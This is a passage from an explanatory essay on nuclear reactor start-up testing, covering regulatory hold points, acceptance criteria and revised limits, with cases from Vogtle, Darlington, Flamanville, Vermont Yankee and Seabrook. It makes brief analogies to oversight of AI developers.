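The 1980 procedure is no longer current. In 1994 the NRC still listed it with companion procedures for the 50, 75 and 100 percent plateaus, but the contents of its inspection manual, updated on 28 August, now list none of the four (NRC, 2026). The start-up section now has a procedure for the AP1000, the Westinghouse pressurized water reactor built at Vogtle. Under the NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019), inspectors select at least four tests per reactor, review the written procedures, watch the tests and evaluate the results. The NRC estimates that this takes 320 to 480 inspection hours.

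The newer procedure includes a useful warning that results may each be within expectations but together point to something unexpected. Inspectors must also check that the licensee has resolved any test deficiencies, but the general requirements don't require them to confirm that the licensee has extrapolated its results to the next plateau. The NRC's 2013 guide still recommends that the plant's own test team decide after each stage whether testing can proceed, but it sets out the fifth item less clearly than the 1980 procedure did.

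### Ascents at Watts Bar and Vogtle

The Tennessee Valley Authority ran more than 40 required tests while raising power at Watts Bar 2, its pressurized water reactor in Tennessee, with pauses at 30, 50 and 75 percent, according to Larson, in *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*. The tests included deliberate trips of both the reactor and the turbine.

The unit first went critical in May 2016 and connected to the grid on 3 June. World Nuclear News' *Watts Bar 2 completes power ascension testing* (2016) reports that a fire in the plant's switchyard interrupted the tests on 30 August. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, which gave staff an unplanned test of its response. It reconnected to the grid on 26 September, after the owner replaced the damaged transformer.

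Four days later, staff ran the last test, in which the plant suddenly lost half its electrical load while at full power and then returned safely to full power. The ascent had taken 119 days from the first grid connection, including nearly four weeks lost to the fire. The unit then had to run at full power for at least 20 days before the owner could declare it in commercial operation.

Vogtle's second reactor got through start-up testing much faster than the first, Unit 3. Georgia Power's *Hot Functional Testing completed for Vogtle Unit 4* (2023) described Unit 3 as being in the "final stages" of start-up testing by 1 May 2023, eight weeks after it went critical, but those stages lasted almost three more months. Coleman's *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests* (2023) notified the NRC on 28 July that the power ascension tests were complete,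 144 days after criticality and three days before commercial operation.

Unit 4 had met 364 required inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria before fuel loading, according to Georgia Power's *Vogtle Unit 4 has received the 103(g) finding*. In a letter dated 26 April, 72 days after criticality, Leighty (2024) reported that the unit's power ascension tests were complete. Unit 3 had taken exactly twice as long.

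Experience with the first unit probably accounts for some of the difference. The NRC also allows later plants to omit some tests of new design features that an earlier plant has already carried out. Neither letter gives test results, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell how much of the time saved came from fewer tests, fewer faults or faster work.

### The anomaly at Arkansas in 1979

Power rose much more slowly at Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2. After testing at 20 percent and a maintenance shutdown, Arkansas Power & Light restarted the reactor on 6 June 1979, tested it at 30 and 40 percent, and reached 50 percent on 24 June. Soon afterwards, staff noticed an odd temperature difference in the hot legs, the large pipes that carry heated water from the reactor to the steam generators. Thermometers on different sides of the same pipe gave readings about 3°F apart.

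From time to time the pattern reversed, with the lower readings rising and the higher ones falling, and stayed that way for 30 seconds to two minutes. When staff went back to the data from 20 percent power, they found the same disagreement, which had been too small for anyone to recognize.

The water was warming by only about 27°F as it passed through the core, and the plant's protection computers used this rise to calculate thermal power. A thermometer reading 3°F too high or too low could therefore put the calculation off by around a tenth.

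Staff first suspected the thermometers. They ruled them out by checking the calibration and by showing that the disagreement changed with the reactor's power but not with its temperature. They then varied the power, pressure, temperature and control rod positions while watching for loose parts, vibration and changes in the core. They found no sign that the core was responsible. The most likely explanation was some flow pattern in the water between the top of the core and the thermometers, but they couldn't identify it.

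On 4 October the company shut the reactor down to look inside. Inspectors measured the internal structures and examined seven fuel assemblies, but found no cause or damage. The company installed more thermometers and sensors to track the anomaly after the restart. Then, on 18 October, an emergency diesel generator failed during a routine test, and the company had to replace the engine. At the end of October, more than four months after first reaching 50 percent, the plant was still shut down with some of its 50 percent tests unfinished. The next planned plateau was 80 percent.

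NRC staff agreed that the company's changes to its temperature instruments raised no unreviewed safety question (Gammill, 1979, *ANO-2 CPC Modifications to Accommodate THOT Anomaly*), but they continued to review the anomaly itself. In a letter to the company on 20 November, the NRC called the anomaly "a condition of operation which is not fully understood".

The NRC did not require an explanation before power could rise. It asked the company to compare the temperature differences at each level up to 50 percent with those from the first ascent, and above 50 percent with the differences it expected. The company also had to propose criteria for when it would continue, act or report to the NRC, and submit them early enough for the NRC to review them before the reactor passed 50 percent. This approach was reasonable because staff could measure the effect and it had caused no visible damage, but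 it relied on the anomaly remaining predictable. The NRC therefore asked the company to keep monitoring it throughout the reactor's first fuel cycle.

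## Hold points: who decides that power may rise

In the United States, the operator of a new reactor normally decides when to raise power to the next plateau, without needing the regulator's approval. The NRC became involved in that decision at Arkansas Nuclear One when it asked to review criteria before the plant passed 50 percent power. In Canada and France, the regulator must approve some plateaus, and the operator decides the rest.

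### What counts as a hold point

A hold point is a point in a procedure that staff may not pass until a named person or body has approved the results so far. It is a regulatory hold point if only the regulator can give that approval. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines a regulatory hold point as one "beyond which the licensee shall not proceed until released by ONR" in *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), a guide for its inspectors.

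A hold point is a decision about whether to proceed, and it often coincides with a plateau, which is a power level, as when staff keep a reactor at 50 percent until someone approves the results. But staff also wait at plateaus for xenon to settle, with no approval pending, and the first regulatory hold point at a refurbished Canadian reactor comes before there is any fuel in the core.

A regulator can also watch a test without controlling what happens next. If Canada's CNSC chooses to witness a test, the licensee must notify it so that its staff can attend. The staff get first-hand evidence, but the licensee doesn't need their permission to continue unless there is also a hold point at that stage.

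A licence covers a whole stage in a plant's life, such as construction or operation, and may contain several hold points. Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which runs the Darlington plant near Toronto, has a licence to build a small reactor there. According to CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for new reactor facilities*, this licence has three hold points: before the foundation, before the reactor vessel, and before full-scale testing without fuel. To get a licence, a Canadian company must show that it is qualified and will protect people and the environment, and at each hold point it must show that it has met the conditions for that step.

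Each country, rather than an international body, decides where hold points go. The IAEA's draft guide *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* leaves them to national law and regulation, but recommends that companies normally need the regulator's authorization to begin nuclear testing. It also advises regulators to consider hold points at other steps that matter for safety, such as tests they want to witness. It doesn't prescribe a number of hold points or a set of power levels. Whatever a country chooses, the licensee keeps the prime responsibility for safety, even when it has done everything the regulator asked.

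### The United States: operators release the plateaus

Under the NRC's 2013 guide, people the licensee designates decide whether power may rise past hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent of full power. In a boiling water reactor, power depends partly on how fast water flows through the core, so the licensee sets the hold points at suitable combinations of power and flow instead. Before anyone approves a rise, the test team reviews any disturbances, anomalies in the core and signs of instability, along with radiation doses and releases.

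Even these hold points are legally binding only when they are part of a plant's licensing basis, the requirements and commitments on which its licence is based. By themselves, the NRC's regulatory guides describe methods that its staff will accept, and a company may propose others.

The NRC influences testing earlier and in other ways. Applicants must describe their test plans in a safety analysis report, which NRC staff evaluate before the agency grants a licence. Licensees should make their test procedures available about 60 days before using them, and inspectors watch some of the tests. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down, and after a long forced shutdown it sometimes decides itself whether the reactor may restart.

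The NRC's last formal decision before start-up normally concerns fuel loading. Vogtle's two new reactors followed the newer licensing route, in which a company gets a single licence to build and run a plant. Under section 52.103(g) of the NRC's regulations, the company may not operate the reactor, which includes loading fuel, until the NRC finds that the acceptance criteria in that licence have been met. The letters reporting the end of Vogtle's power ascension tests contained no request for permission.

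The NRC therefore makes this decision without results from any test that needs a running reactor. It accepts this and expects applicants to describe those tests elsewhere in their safety documents.

Under the older route, a company gets a construction permit and later an operating licence. The NRC often granted the operating licence in two parts. A low-power licence let the company load fuel and test the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power, and going higher required a full-power licence. In effect, 5 percent was a regulatory hold point, although the NRC treated going past it as a licensing decision.

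The low-power licence allowed testing to begin while arguments about emergency planning continued. Section 50.47(d) of the NRC's regulations allows it to grant this licence without first ruling on emergency plans for the surrounding area, because low-power testing carries less risk. The Shoreham plant on Long Island received its low-power licence in 1985, but a dispute over evacuation plans delayed its full-power licence until 1989. By then its owner had agreed to close it, and it never entered commercial operation.

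### Canada's four regulatory hold points

CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for facility refurbishments* explains that operators of refurbished Canadian reactors need the regulator's consent before loading fuel, before leaving the guaranteed shutdown state, before exceeding 1 percent of full power and before exceeding 35 percent. In the guaranteed shutdown state, staff make sure that the reactor cannot go critical by accident, for instance by dissolving a large amount of neutron absorber in its heavy water and locking the equipment that could remove it.

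The operating licence requires these consents, so an operator that went ahead without one would breach it. The commissioners who head the CNSC set the hold points in a formal proceeding. For Darlington and for Bruce, another Ontario plant, they have delegated the authority to release them to one official, Ramzi Jammal, the CNSC's chief regulatory operations officer.

Above 35 percent power, the operator needs no further consent. Once a Darlington reactor is running steadily at full power, OPG must report what it did on the way up from 35 percent. At new reactors, the CNSC's commissioning rules require it to approve the power intervals at which high-power tests take place, so it can decide where a reactor will pause without having to approve each increase that follows.

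OPG also has its own hold points, called restart control hold points. There are at least nine, and the ninth marks the reactor as available for commercial operation.

### Darlington 4 in 2025 and 2026

Unit 4 was the last of Darlington's four reactors to be refurbished. Its refurbishment took 968 days, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Darlington 4 back online*. In August 2025, Jammal's *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1* gave consent to load fuel. Consents for the other three hold points followed early in 2026.

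| Step that needed consent | OPG's request | CNSC's consent | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading fuel | 22 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 6 |
| Leaving guaranteed shutdown | 17 January 2026 | 19 January 2026 | 2 |
| Exceeding 1 percent | 12 February 2026 | 16 February 2026 | 4 |
| Exceeding 35 percent | 4 March 2026 | 7 March 2026 | 3 |

The second request and the last consent are both dated on a Saturday. *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 2* (Jammal, 2026) allowed OPG to restart the reactor at low power for testing. *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 4* (Jammal, 2026) then removed the last regulatory limit on its power. QP Briefing, an Ontario political news service, reported that Unit 4 reached full power late on a Thursday, 142 days ahead of its planned return on 2 August. That would be 12 March, five days after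 the last consent. By then, about 200 days had passed since OPG first asked to load fuel, and OPG had spent 15 of those days waiting for answers to its requests.

Three days would be far too short to review a rebuilt reactor from scratch, but most of the review came before OPG's request. CNSC and OPG staff had agreed on a protocol for each reactor that listed the documents OPG had to deliver and when. CNSC's *Regulatory hold points* describes how CNSC staff at the site carried out inspections and technical reviews in step with OPG's schedule. With its request, OPG submitted a completion assurance document to show that it had met the conditions for that hold point. By then, CNSC staff would probably have known about most of the problems.

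At Unit 2, the first reactor OPG refurbished, CNSC staff could finish an assessment before OPG formally applied. Jammal (2020), in *CNSC authorizes removal of Regulatory Hold Point 4 for Darlington Unit 2*, cited a staff assessment dated 7 May, four days before OPG asked to exceed 35 percent. For fuel loading at the same reactor, the staff assessment came two weeks before the request, according to CNSC's *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1*. At Unit 4, each staff assessment has the same date as the consent, so staff finished it after OPG applied. But this was the fourth time in about six years that the two organizations had been through the process at Darlington.

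Some of the speed came from deferring work. In CNSC's *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 3* (2026), Jammal concluded that OPG had met all the prerequisites for exceeding 1 percent, but added a special condition because of "the large number of items being deferred". OPG was still sending requests to defer items on 15 February, three days after its formal application and the day before the consent. CNSC staff accepted that the deferrals would not noticeably increase the risk.

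Many of the items were due after the 35 percent hold point, when OPG would need no further consent from the CNSC. So Jammal asked OPG to report on them before their new deadlines, and to give firm completion dates for any that would still be unfinished when the refurbishment ended. The CNSC would track every item until it was finished. Deferring the items may have been sensible, but it weakened the hold point. Until the CNSC gave its consent, OPG had to finish an item or justify its delay in order to raise power. Afterwards, the CNSC had to press OPG to finish it. At Darlington 3, the CNSC gave its consent despite a known defect.

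### France, Finland and Britain

France's nuclear regulator, ASN (ASNR since a 2025 merger), kept control until later in the power ascent of Flamanville 3, the country's first EPR, a type of large pressurized water reactor. *Décision no 2024-DC-0780 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 7 mai 2024* (2024), which authorized the reactor's commissioning, required the operator, EDF, to get the regulator's agreement before first criticality, before exceeding 25 percent power, and again before exceeding 80 percent. EDF could decide on its own to pass the plateaus in between, including one at 60 percent.

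EDF had to submit its test results and a list of unresolved faults in important equipment with its request to exceed 80 percent power. For each fault, it had to justify the delay and say when it would finish the repair. It sent a first version of this file after the tests at 60 percent and updated it after those at 80 percent, so the regulator could start reading before it had all the results. EDF also had to report to the regulator at least weekly until the reactor first reached full power, and to the public at least monthly.

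ASN's agreement to first criticality could also lapse. If a new problem threatened that step after ASN had agreed, EDF had to tell the regulator how it planned to fix the problem. If ASN considered the repairs significant, EDF had to apply again.

ASN (2024) agreed to first criticality on 2 September, three days after EDF's request. EDF applied to pass the 25 percent hold point on 21 January 2025 and received approval on 31 January, according to ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025). Its request to exceed 80 percent also took ten days, from 2 to 12 December, during which EDF supplemented it twice. ASNR based that agreement on EDF's file and its own spot checks between 25 and 80 percent (*Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625*, 2025). More than ten months passed between the last two agreements, but the regulator's formal review took only ten days.

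Finland's Olkiluoto 3 is also an EPR, but its regulator, STUK, set hold points at different power levels. A notice by the Bulgarian regulator BNRA lists them as 5, 30 and 60 percent, besides the permit for first criticality. The two reactors share a basic design, so physics alone can't have determined the levels. World Nuclear News' *TVO cleared to start up OL3 reactor* reported that STUK gave the criticality permit while some issues were still open and planned to check them at the plant before the reactor started. STUK sets detailed safety requirements under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act. When it issues a new guide, it decides separately how the guide applies to a plant already under construction, according to its *Guide YVL A.3* (2019).

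In Britain, ONR's inspectors choose the hold points for each project according to its risks, its novelty and the company's record, so there is no standard set of levels. They can use primary or derived powers. Primary powers come from the 36 standard conditions attached to every nuclear site licence, and a company that disobeys a decision made under them commits an offence. Derived powers come from the company's own written procedures, in which it agrees to wait for ONR's permission at certain points. Derived powers have no statutory basis, but if a company ignores them, ONR can consider using its primary powers or other enforcement. For less important steps, ONR may release a hold point by email or in the minutes of a meeting.

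| Country | The regulator must approve | The operator decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fuel loading, or a low-power and then a full-power licence | Hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent | The NRC's decisions are binding; the operator's hold points are binding if they are in the licensing basis |
| Canada (refurbished reactors) | Fuel loading, leaving guaranteed shutdown, exceeding 1 and 35 percent | Its own additional hold points and all rises above 35 percent | Condition of the operating licence |
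| France (Flamanville 3) | Commissioning, including fuel loading; first criticality; exceeding 25 and 80 percent | Other plateaus, including 60 percent | Requirements attached to the commissioning decision |
| Finland (Olkiluoto 3) | First criticality, exceeding 5, 30 and 60 percent | Rises between and above those levels | Permit from STUK for each step |
| Britain | Points that ONR chooses for each project | All other steps | Binding under primary powers; no statutory basis under derived powers |

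### Should the operator or the regulator decide?

Operators know their own plants best. The test team has run every test and knows which instruments have been unreliable and which results took several attempts. A regulator sees much less. NRC inspectors may select as few as four start-up tests for inspection at an AP1000, and ASNR relied on spot checks. A regulator would need something close to a second test team to judge each plateau as thoroughly as the operator does.

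Regulators can draw on problems at other plants. The first EPRs to operate had shown fluctuations in the flow of water entering the core. EDF had allowed for this in its safety case, but ASN still required it to submit, by the end of 2026, a detailed design and installation schedule for a device to limit the fluctuations.

Regulators can also decide quickly, which weakens the argument for operator control based on speed. At Darlington 4 and Flamanville 3, the regulators answered every request within ten days. These reviews were short because the regulators had followed the work for months, which takes a large and experienced staff. A regulator that began its review only when the request arrived would take much longer. ONR typically advises companies to plan for three months, although this depends on the size and quality of the submission.

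Delay is also expensive enough to tempt an operator to raise power too soon. A Darlington reactor can supply about 878 megawatts, or roughly 21,000 megawatt-hours a day. If that electricity sold for 100 dollars per megawatt-hour, each day of lost full-power output would cost about 2 million dollars in sales. Operators try to protect the decision from this pressure by having a separate group approve the results, as EDF did with an internal committee, but the members of such a committee still work for the company that loses the money.

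An outside regulator doesn't lose those sales, but other things can weaken its independence. ONR warns its inspectors that getting involved too early or too often may influence the company's own decisions, or lead it to think they have accepted an unfinished proposal. But quick reviews depend on early involvement. In urgent cases, ONR lets inspectors read a nearly final draft, but they may not give formal feedback until the company officially submits it. This gives them time to understand the case without helping to write it.

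The regulators granted all seven requests at Darlington 4 and Flamanville 3. That record doesn't show whether their approval was a formality, because a company that knows the inspectors are dissatisfied will probably wait before it applies, so the regulator's objections would lead to a late request rather than a refusal. The published letters don't show it either, because they cite the staff assessments but leave out the reasoning in them.

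Even so, they make someone answerable. Each Canadian letter gives a named official, the legal basis and any special conditions, and EDF can challenge a French decision before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. When an American operator releases its own hold point, outsiders may learn the reasons only later. The NRC recommends that the licensee's start-up report justify accepting any system that didn't perform as predicted, but the report comes after the reactor has passed the hold point. However, an operator may treat the regulator's consent as proof of safety and examine its own results less carefully. The IAEA guards against this by leaving the prime responsibility for safety with the licensee.

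It seems best for the operator to review every plateau and for the regulator to hold a veto at a few, but it is harder to say which ones. The CNSC gives its last consent at 35 percent of full power. Yet a reactor shut down from full power produces nearly three times as much decay heat as one shut down from that level, and some of the hardest tests need high power. ASNR kept its veto until 80 percent. The difference may reflect how familiar the designs were, since reactors of Darlington's type had been running there since the early 1990s and Flamanville 3 was the first EPR in France. If so, regulators should keep a late veto where experience is limited, and a developer training an AI model larger than any before it would have very little.

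## When a measurement crosses its limit: stopping, stepping back and re-analysing

A hold point protects a plant only if people act on bad results, no matter who has the authority to release it. After a bad result, staff pause the start-up or reduce power, work out what the measurement means, and continue once they have fixed the problem or concluded that it is harmless. Sometimes they also revise the limit, and outsiders then have to judge whether the change reflects something the engineers learned or just makes the test easier to pass.

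### Fixing the criterion before the test

Where the CNSC's commissioning rules are part of a plant's licence, each test procedure must define the acceptance criteria, and the licensee must document their technical basis before running the test. The CNSC may want to approve some criteria itself, and it identifies these when it reviews the commissioning program.

Ideally, staff measure something that bears directly on safety. Often they can't, because the part that matters is inside the reactor vessel, so they measure something they can access and calculate what it implies about that part. The criterion is only as reliable as that calculation, and changing the calculation also changes the criterion.

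Under the Canadian guidance, acceptance criteria should not change during a test, especially if they are linked to safety. The CNSC gives no reason, but an example suggests one. Suppose a pump must deliver at least 100 litres per second and it delivers 94. If staff can now decide that 90 is enough, the pump could never have failed the test. There may be a good case for 90, but the engineers are making it after learning that they need it, while an expensive plant is held up.

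Criteria can still change under this rule. Updating the safety analysis is one of the corrections the CNSC allows after a deviation, and a new analysis may justify a new limit for the next test.

### Dealing with a deviation

The CNSC counts a missed criterion as a deviation. It also counts a test as a deviation, even with a good reading, if staff could not run it in full, if an accidental change to its steps affects the criterion, or if it was run under the wrong conditions.

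Staff first make the plant and the people in it safe. They then assess what the deviation means for safety, look for its root cause, and decide whether commissioning can continue. Depending on the cause, they may repeat the test, modify the design, update the safety analysis or correct the procedure. If they change the design, they should repeat every test the change affects. Testing may resume only after the commissioning organization has settled the issue and the relevant parties have approved the solution.

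They also check how the deviation affects other tests, past and future. Suppose staff at the 50 percent plateau discover that a feedwater flow meter reads 4 percent low. Their heat balance has been understating the power, so the reactor is at about 52 percent, and it was at about 26 percent during the previous plateau. They have to correct the earlier results as well as the meter. Before changing later tests in response, they must show that the new tests stay within the safety analysis and don't invalidate the old results.

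### Vermont Yankee's steam dryer

In March 2006 the NRC allowed Entergy, the operator of the Vermont Yankee plant, to raise the reactor's maximum thermal power from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts, an increase of 20 percent. Although the reactor was more than thirty years old, nobody had run it above its original limit, so Entergy raised the power in plateaus for the same reasons the staff of a new plant would.

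Vermont Yankee was a boiling water reactor, in which the water boils inside the reactor vessel. Before the steam leaves for the turbine, it passes through a steam dryer, a steel structure 17 feet wide that removes water droplets. The dryer has no safety function, but if it broke up, loose pieces could hit safety equipment.

Power increases at other plants had made this a real concern. The original dryers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois suffered severe damage at higher power, and inspectors found cracked welds in the dryers at Dresden, another Illinois plant. Couture (2012), in *Steam Dryer Call*, describes dryers of this type with internal braces that had broken off and cracks through the outer hood. Entergy's engineers attributed the failures to fatigue, in which repeated loads crack metal even though each load is too small to break it on its own.

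Fast-moving steam can produce such a load. When it flows past the opening of a side pipe, it sheds vortices, as air does when blown across the neck of a bottle. The faster the steam moves, the more often vortices form. If their frequency matches the natural frequency of the side pipe, the pressure swings can grow sharply. A plant with little vibration at 100 percent power could therefore resonate at 110 percent.

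Measurements at lower power are a poor guide to such an effect. NRC staff audited Entergy's first analysis in August 2004 and concluded that it did not sufficiently show that the dryer would stay intact. Among other problems, Entergy had based the loads on measurements from other plants and had not validated its extrapolation to higher power. Entergy dropped the extrapolation in its *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station Technical Specification Proposed Change No. 263* (2005). It calculated the stresses at existing power from the plant's own data, put the highest at about 25 percent of the fatigue limit, and proposed to monitor how the loads changed as power increased.

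Entergy had already strengthened the dryer, replacing half-inch plates with one-inch plates. But a closer inspection in November 2005 found 62 cracks, compared with 16 the year before, according to the Rutland Herald's *Vermont Yankee has more cracks; probe demanded* (2005). The NRC considered the reactor safe to restart at its existing power. Its advisory committee on reactor safeguards judged that monitoring during the planned power increase would detect any resonance before a component failed.

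The NRC spent about 11,000 hours on its review, compared with a target of 3,900 for a power increase of this size. Its staff still settled the last important questions by attaching conditions to the licence (Reyes, 2006, *Status Report on Power Uprates*). This meant relying on the power ascent to test what the analysis could not establish.

### How the two limits worked

Entergy had no gauges on the dryer, so it used strain gauges on the four main steam lines, which measured how much the pipes stretched as the pressure inside them fluctuated. An acoustic model converted those readings into pressures on the dryer, and a structural model converted the pressures into stress. Entergy had tested the acoustic model on a small-scale replica. The contractor received eight measurements from the replica's steam piping and had to predict the pressures on the replica's dryer without seeing the measured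 values.

The fatigue limit, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, was 13,600 pounds per square inch (psi). Engineers worked back from it through the models to draw a curve of the greatest strain they would allow at each frequency. This curve was the Level 1 limit. Level 2 was based on 80 percent of the fatigue limit, or 10,880 psi.

If any part of the strain data from any steam line reached the Level 2 curve, Entergy had to stop raising power until an engineering evaluation justified continuing. If the data reached the Level 1 curve, it had to reduce power until the strain was back below that curve. The gap between the two curves gave the engineers time to investigate at constant power. With a single limit, Entergy would have had to either set it low and reduce power often, or set it high and get no warning.

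The relation between the fatigue limit and the strain curve can be simplified to

allowed strain = F / [a(1 + u)]

where F is the fatigue limit, a is the stress that the models predict for each unit of strain, and u is an allowance for uncertainty. If better instruments let engineers reduce u from 0.5 to 0.2, the allowed strain rises by 25 percent, though the metal is no stronger than before. Engineers can therefore have good reason to raise the curve. They can also raise it too far, if they underestimate u or a.

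Power could rise by no more than 16 megawatts an hour, about 1 percent of the original maximum. Staff compared the strain data with the curves every hour and held power for four hours at each 2.5 percent step and 96 hours at each 5 percent plateau. The licence conditions sent to Entergy (Ennis 2006, *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station*) required the company to give the NRC its evaluation at 105, 110 and 115 percent, then wait 96 hours after the agency confirmed receipt before raising power further. The wait gave the NRC time to object, and Entergy had promised not to go higher if NRC staff found a safety concern.

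### Three stops on the way to 120 percent

Entergy began raising power on 4 March. The next day, at 105 percent, strain in one steam line reached Level 2. Entergy decided it was safe to stay at that power while it investigated, and NRC staff independently reviewed the data and agreed.

| Power, percent of original maximum | Date in 2006 | Result | NRC staff's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 5 March | Strain reached Level 2 | No objection to 110 percent, on 31 March |
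| 110 | Early April | Data within the limits | No objection to 115 percent |
| 112.5 | 6 April | Strain reached Level 2 again | No objection to 115 percent, on 21 April |
| 115 | Late April | NRC staff reviewed the data | Clearance for 120 percent, on 25 April |
| 117.5 | Late April or early May | Strain and moisture in the steam both reached limits | Review of the data and of Entergy's revised limits |
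| 120 | 5 May | Full new power | Further monitoring |

Entergy finished its first evaluation on 26 March. *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power* (Manoly, 2006) reports that the company had improved both models and installed more precise equipment for recording the strain. It now calculated that the highest stress in the dryer was 2,920 psi, or 21 percent of the fatigue limit, with 2,321 psi from acoustic loads and 599 psi from turbulence.

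The strain reached an 80 percent limit when the stress was at 21 percent because the curve applied to each frequency separately. One narrow peak could touch the curve while adding very little to the total stress. Entergy redrew the curve to allow higher peaks. If the strain rose to the new Level 1 curve in all four steam lines, the projected stress would be 9,866 psi. That is 27 percent below the fatigue limit, although Manoly puts the margin at about 40 percent, apparently by dividing the difference by 9,866 instead of 13,600.

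NRC staff reviewed this work with consultants from Argonne National Laboratory. They also compared the new curve with strain data from Quad Cities 2, the only operating American boiling water reactor with instruments on its dryer. The Vermont Yankee limit was well below the Quad Cities data at high frequencies but above them at some low frequencies. The higher limit at low frequencies was a weak point, because Entergy later attributed the dryer failures at similar plants to pressure swings below 50 cycles per second. The staff let the ascent continue but committed to making sure Entergy watched the low frequencies closely.

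Meanwhile, inspectors at Quad Cities 2 found a large crack in the skirt of its replacement dryer, which was less than a year old. Entergy checked the same area of its own dryer and calculated a stress below 1,000 psi, using a more cautious assumption about how quickly vibrations die away. The Quad Cities operator eventually traced the crack to difficulties during installation.

The second stop came at 112.5 percent, because of a peak at 143 cycles per second, a rate that puts metal through more than 12 million cycles a day. In a second memo with the same title, Manoly (2006) reports that Entergy raised its allowance for one of the acoustic model's uncertainties from 15 to 25 percent. This lowered the curve overall, but Entergy raised it at the resonant peaks, again because those peaks contributed little to the total. The calculated stress had risen to 3,287 psi, 24 percent of the fatigue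 limit.

At 117.5 percent, the moisture left in the steam by the dryer also reached its limit. Entergy was monitoring this moisture as a possible sign of damage. It reassessed the limits once more and reached 120 percent on 5 May, 62 days after it started. The first two stops took 41 of those days.

### Sound re-analysis or moved goalposts?

The plant reached a strain limit three times, and each time Entergy reassessed its limits and then raised power. Entergy did the analysis, wanted the extra output and knew what result it needed. In a letter to Massachusetts state legislators, NRC (2006) called the limits "administrative". A sceptic might conclude that only visible damage would have stopped the power increase.

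Re-analysing only when a measurement reaches a limit can also loosen the limits overall, even if each revision is honest. Engineers correct curves that are too strict because the plant soon reaches them, but they have no reason to re-examine curves that are too generous, because the plant stays below them. Reviewing the models at every plateau, including those where all the data are within limits, would reduce this bias.

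Still, the Vermont Yankee revisions look sound to me in the respect that matters here, because Entergy changed its estimate of how strain relates to stress but left the fatigue limit at 13,600 psi.

The NRC had also foreseen that the curve might need redrawing. In the licence conditions, it required Entergy to submit its method for redrawing it before the ascent, and barred the company from loosening the Level 1 criteria or the method used to set them without approval. One of the changes, the larger uncertainty allowance, went against Entergy's interest.

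The size of the margin matters even more. At 112.5 percent power, the models would have had to understate the stress by a factor of about four for the dryer to reach its fatigue limit. Suppose instead that the original models had given 14,000 psi and the improved ones 12,000. The plant would have passed only because of the re-analysis, and a small error in it could have let the dryer crack. A regulator should be much more reluctant to accept a revised limit in that case. The same applies when an AI developer revises a threshold that its model has just failed.

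The licence conditions also required Entergy to return to the original power level if it had not resolved the uncertainties in its dryer analysis within 90 days of the licence change. Without a deadline like this, a provisional allowance can easily become permanent.

Later inspections support the decision to continue. Couture reports that full examinations of the dryer in 2007, 2008 and 2010, and a partial one in 2011, found no fatigue cracks that had formed since the power increase. Older cracks, which Entergy attributed to stress corrosion, appeared stable. These findings come from a draft in which Entergy was asking to inspect the dryer less often, so the company had an interest in a favourable reading, but the draft cites a separate inspection record for each year.

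### Darlington 3: consent with a known defect

At Vermont Yankee, engineers had to find out whether anything was wrong, but at Darlington 3 in July 2023, OPG knew that two fuel channels, X10 and F21, had the wrong orifices. Each fuel channel in this type of Canadian reactor has its own cooling-water pipe, and some of these pipes contain an orifice, a restriction that helps set the flow. Because the orifices were wrong, the flow in X10 and F21 differed from the design.

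OPG asked on 6 July for consent to exceed 35 percent power, and Jammal gave it two days later. CNSC staff had accepted that the reactor could run safely at up to full power with the different flows, provided OPG took measures to compensate. OPG's first set of measures covered only the first 80 full-power days. A full-power day is the energy the reactor produces in one day at full power, so 80 of them would last 160 days at half power. In that time, OPG had to complete further studies and a second fuelling strategy for the longer term.

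The CNSC tracked this work as a formal action item with a due date. If OPG failed to satisfy CNSC staff by then, it would have to ask the commissioners for approval to keep operating. Jammal described the consent as a "risk informed decision, used in special circumstances".

Canadian rules allow a licensee to resolve a deviation by changing how the plant operates instead of repairing it. At Darlington, the staff knew the cause and location of the problem and could calculate its effect, so this choice was easier to defend than it would have been at Arkansas in 1979, where nobody could explain the temperature anomaly. Replacing the orifices would probably have meant a longer shutdown and work close to radioactive pipes.

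The condition also put the burden on OPG, because if OPG did nothing, it would need a new approval to continue. Even so, the CNSC gave up some of its leverage when it let the power rise, as with the deferred work at Darlington 4.

### Seabrook: the operators who did not stop

On 22 June 1989, staff at Seabrook, a new pressurized water reactor in New Hampshire, were testing at about 3 percent power whether natural circulation would cool the core without the main pumps. A valve that sends steam to the condenser stuck open, according to the NRC's *Manual Reactor Trip During Natural Circulation Testing* (1989). The extra steam flow cooled the reactor's water, which contracted and lowered the level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the cooling circuit's pressure.

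The test required operators to shut the reactor down by hand if the pressurizer level fell to a set minimum. When it did, they instead restored the system that adds water to the circuit and raised the level. The pressure then rose to another manual shutdown limit, and this time they shut the reactor down.

The immediate danger was probably small at such low power, but the NRC responded forcefully. It sent an inspection team (Hodges, 1989, *Activities for the Week of 6/27/89*). Under the NRC's *Confirmatory Action Letter (CAL) 89-11*, the company committed to review the event and make the necessary corrections before restarting. NRC officials held public meetings about the test, and on 7 September they met the company at an enforcement conference, where the agency discusses possible violations.

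At one of the meetings, NRC officials said that the operators had failed to trip the reactor and that the company had failed to promptly review and deal with their performance. The stuck valve was a mechanical fault of the kind start-up testing exists to find, so finding it was no disgrace. Staff could repair the valve, test it again, and work out which other tests had depended on it.

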